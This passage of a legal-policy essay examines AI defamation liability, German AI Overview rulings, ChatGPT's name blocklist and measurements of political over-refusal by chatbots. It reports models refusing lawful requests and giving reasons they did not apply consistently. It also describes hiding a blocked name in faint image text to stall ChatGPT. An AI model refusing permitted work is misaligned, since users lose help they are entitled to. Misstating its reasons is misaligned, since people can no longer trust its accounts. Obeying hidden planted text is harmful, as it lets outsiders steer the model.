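Volokh argues that Section 230 will rarely protect AI companies, because the false statements come from their own models and not from someone else. Henderson and colleagues think protection depends on how a system is designed. A system that only quotes other websites may qualify, while one that writes its own text probably does not, and many products do both.

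They see a perverse incentive in this. A developer that copies a harmful passage word for word might be protected, while one that trains its model to rewrite the passage more safely could lose the protection. Copyright law creates the opposite incentive, because a fair use defence weakens as a system relies more closely on particular sources. They propose that trying in good faith to remove false speech should not increase a developer's liability. A 2023 Senate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would have excluded generative AI from Section 230 altogether, but did not become law.

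Courts have not settled the question. When Google asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's suit, it argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams denied the motion in full, stressing that Delaware requires very little of a complaint at this stage. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

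In *Bouck*, another early-stage case, a court accepted the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision does not bind other courts.

In an August 2026 ruling on social media, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early. If he is right about the effect, the ruling makes even a successful defence more expensive for hosts and for any AI company that can still invoke Section 230.

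### The Munich ruling and its rivals

A German regional court, LG München I (2026), has rejected notice-and-takedown protection for AI search summaries in a case brought by two related publishing companies. In January 2026, a search for one publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, Google's automatic summary of search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

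The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers resubmitted it through Google's online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law generally makes search engines liable for linked pages only after notice of an obvious violation. The court held that this rule did not apply because the overview was Google's own content. Google could check the overview against its sources without contacting anyone. The publishers could not sue the source websites over a claim that none of them had made.

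Google argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the court found that Google had not substantiated this. The court also held that an AI overview, unlike a list of links, is not essential for using the internet. A judge who takes that view will see less harm in a refusal, since users can still follow the links.

The ruling imposes liability without fault, but it is less severe than the strict liability in the table. It awarded no damages, and Google faces a fine only if the prohibited claims appear again. The court left open whether a duty to check should arise only after a notice, since Google had received one, but it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

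Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about a perfume company's trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker reports that the court declined to treat the summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, because users understand that the summaries draw on other websites. The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the two cases involved different areas of law and different kinds of harm.

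Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability, citing decisions from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That list omits Berlin, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle. It dismissed the claim because the summary was not false, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question.

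### Takedown laws for AI-generated material

American lawmakers have applied notice and takedown to some AI-generated content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a notice. The Cato Institute objects that the law has no penalty for false reports and predicts that platforms will remove lawful satire and sexual content. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would also protect hosts that remove unauthorised replicas after a notice, through a safe harbour modelled on the DMCA.

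Under both measures, a notice to a host concerns an image or recording that already exists. The takedown studies therefore apply more directly to these measures than to notice-and-blocking, even if AI made the material.

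## What is known about refusals by AI models

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not produce the name David Mayer. It stopped with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Within days they found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood and Turley had both complained publicly about false statements by ChatGPT, so these blocks look much like takedowns.

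### From one complaint to a list of names

Hood was the mayor of a district northwest of Melbourne. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public told him that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. In April 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and gave it 28 days to correct the claim. About a month later, according to *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* on the technology blog Techdirt, a reader of the blog noticed that ChatGPT failed when Hood's name came up.

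Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI agreed within the 28 days to filter out the false statements. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reports that Hood's lawyer also described a settlement. But Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that he had dropped the case, largely because of the cost. Wilding (2024), of the University of Technology Sydney, adds that Hood would have struggled to prove that enough people had seen the statement to justify substantial damages. Whichever account is right, Hood objected to one false story, and OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from mentioning him at all.

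The block was a filter outside the model that checked the text before the user saw it and reacted to a name in any context. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that ChatGPT failed even when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Many people are called David Mayer, and Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also let third parties stop ChatGPT from answering a user. One engineer hid the name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped for no visible reason. A website owner could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

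These requests were lawful, and most were harmless. The block did not affect OpenAI's API, which programmers use to build the company's models into their own software. Anyone who used the API could still get text about Hood, true or false. A company worried about every false statement would have had reason to filter the API too. One guess is that OpenAI thought business customers would not tolerate software that halts at an ordinary name. That would fit the worked example of the name block, where blocking is worthwhile only if the lost answers have very little value. Another guess is that OpenAI expected those customers to answer for what they published.

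### Defamation, privacy or a glitch

OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it lifted that block within about a week of the first reports. It also said, in a statement quoted by Mind Matters, that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

Ars Technica nevertheless concluded that the names were probably on the list because of complaints about false answers. Techdirt called this speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI had never disputed his account. The evidence is good for Hood, because the block appeared soon after his threat. It is weaker for Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment claim. He complained in print in April 2023, but told 404 Media that he had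 never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) infers that blocking is the default response to "egregious, potentially expensive errors".

Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had written in 2023 about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain, another law professor, had not threatened to sue or asked for a block. Techdirt found no known reason for the block on Faber.

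The case of Mark Walters is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that ChatGPT refuses certain names because of defamation risk. Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 over a false statement that he had embezzled money, and a Georgia judge refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). Yet ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica tried his name in December 2024. If fear of damages alone had determined which names were blocked, his should have been one of the most likely.

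Privacy law explains some refusals. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarizes the results of an investigation that four Canadian regulators published in May 2026. OpenAI told the regulators that when someone asks it to correct personal information, it verifies that the information belongs to that person, checks whether the model produces it, and may then try to correct the model by further training. If that fails, it adds the person's details, such as a name, to a "blocklist". One filter looks for these details in users' prompts and another in ChatGPT's answers.

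This is the best evidence that a legal demand can make an AI company refuse lawful requests, because it comes from the company. But the demand rests on a right to have personal information corrected, and the company could act on it even if it did not fear a jury. The refusal also has a technical cause, because nobody can edit a model like a database. For that reason, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction". OpenAI's account of its procedure also does not establish how any of the six names got on the list.

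OpenAI asks people who want personal data removed from ChatGPT for proof of identity, links to the chats concerned and detailed reasons, according to its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. The company says it weighs privacy against free expression and the public interest, and may decline a request. It also says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and relies on what the requester sends. Proof of identity should stop people from having a rival's data removed, but it will not expose someone who falsely denies a conviction.

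OpenAI has since found narrower remedies. It told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest, much as Volokh proposed. It can also prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. The privacy group noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, which noyb attributes to web search. In an earlier noyb case, over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had said it could only block prompts.

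Whatever the liability rule, developers also have less reason to make a model refuse questions about people if it makes fewer false statements about them. In OpenAI's own tests with short biographies, GPT-5's reasoning version had an error rate of 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it.

Some blocks lasted a long time. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, still got the error message when it asked about Turley in April 2025, two years after his complaint. That September, Turley (2025) wrote in *AI and the New Frontier of Torts* that the problem continued "to this day". That was more than a year ago, and OpenAI may since have replaced his block with a narrower one.

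### Flyers and limericks about governments

The blocked names are a handful of cases, but the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured how often models refuse political requests. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Meta funds it through a trust, and one of the models it tested was Meta's, but the Board says the company had no role in the research.

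In March 2026 the Board sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of request: a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting violence. Each request concerned one of four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, in one of ten jurisdictions. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board planned to send each request to each model five times, for 14,000 responses, but obtained 13,524 because of technical failures.

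The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and non-violent limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group (confidence interval 2.8 to 27), so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. The AI models refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups. They refused more than 90% of requests involving violence, but many of those refusals are not over-refusals, because an argument for attacking a head of state is not plainly harmless.

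The Board's refusal count included outright refusals as well as responses such as a flyer that praised its target or an opinion that gave both sides without a yes or no. The 41% therefore includes some answers that a user might have found helpful.

The queries came from Australia, where a flyer against the Saudi government is legal, so most of the refused requests for flyers and limericks were lawful. The Board is right to call these refusals a problem for free expression. But where its text gives both rates for a single model, they are hard to reconcile with liability as the cause.

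| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

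One of two Google models refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions, and the other refused none. Google faces the same Thai and Saudi law whichever model a customer uses, so the difference must come from how Google built or trained the models.

Legal risk also seems unlikely to explain the models' refusals about Taiwan. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, and a developer has no more to fear from its law than from Japan's, but the models refused requests about it more often than requests about any other permissive jurisdiction. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the Taiwan requests and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. (The Board's table of these rates seems to mislabel several other models, since its Google and DeepSeek figures match the text only if swapped.) A likelier explanation is that the models had learned to treat Taiwan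 as a sensitive subject, either from their training data or from later training to avoid controversy.

Some models cited the law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the King of Thailand, saying this would violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, and it found models citing rules they did not apply. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but produced one against Donald Trump every time. A model trained on many documents about Thai prosecutions may mention them even if no one at Google was worried about being prosecuted.

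Concern for the user is another possible cause. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction, 57% of their recorded reasoning mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive jurisdictions. Advising against protest is sensible for a user in Riyadh but not for one in Brisbane.

The Board says it cannot determine the cause, but it thinks the results probably reflect some mixture of training data, later training and companies' worries about "risk and liability". Because it switched off the cloud providers' safety filters and reached the models through APIs, its method would have missed a block like the one on Hood's name. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so the rates for individual models are already out of date.

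### More openness, but not less legal risk

If liability drove most refusals, they should rise and fall with legal risk. Assessments by the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, allow a rough check. In February 2024 it found that six leading AI systems often refused lawful but controversial requests. By April 2025 it saw signs of greater openness. In *"That Violates My Policies"*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) then gave eight models 64 lawful prompts each, on subjects such as reproductive rights and the legacy of colonialism. They report that refusals had fallen since 2024, that outright refusals had become rare, and that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had improved notably.

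Every model except Alibaba's Qwen3 answered at least 73% of the prompts, and the models from xAI, Google and Meta answered more than 90%. The published scores imply rates of about 80% for GPT-5 and 53% for Qwen3.

Legal risk did not obviously fall over the same period. Walters's suit went ahead in January 2024, and OpenAI did not win it until May 2025, a month after the think tank noted the change. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. A Rome court annulled the fine only in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Wolf River's defamation suit was still held up in the summer of 2025 over which court should hear it, according to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Companies made their models more open while these cases were pending, so fear of being sued probably does not explain most of the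 earlier refusals.

But these prompts are a poor test of the prediction about defamation. Nobody can sue over an essay on colonialism, so companies could loosen their limits on political topics with little legal risk and stay strict about named people. OpenAI seems to have done this, since ChatGPT was still refusing to discuss Turley in the month the think tank reported more openness.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to companies' design choices, reasoning that the training data are unlikely to vary much. This assumption is hard to check because, as they also found, no company meaningfully discloses its training data. Their results suggest that even under strict law, companies have some choice over how restrictive their models are. They describe China's rules as strict state control over AI-generated content, and Alibaba's model was by far the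 most restrictive. Yet DeepSeek, which is also Chinese, answered about 80% of the prompts, the same share as GPT-5. Most models were also more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same point, though the post is no more unlawful. Reputation is probably a factor here, since a post is more likely to become public with the company's name attached.

Neither assessment covers copyright, the subject of most of the takedown research. The nearest equivalent of the Bits of Freedom experiment would be asking a model for a chapter of a nineteenth-century book. Nobody owns the copyright, so a refusal would be as needless as the Dutch providers' removals. But the refusal could have several causes. A filter that stops a model from copying out long passages may not distinguish an old book from a new one, and a company may want such a filter to keep outsiders from extracting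 its training data.

To isolate the effect of liability on refusals, a researcher would have to compare the same model under different laws. The German rulings on AI search summaries make this possible. The researcher could ask Google the same questions about the same companies from Munich and Vienna, before and after the appeals, and count how often no summary appears.
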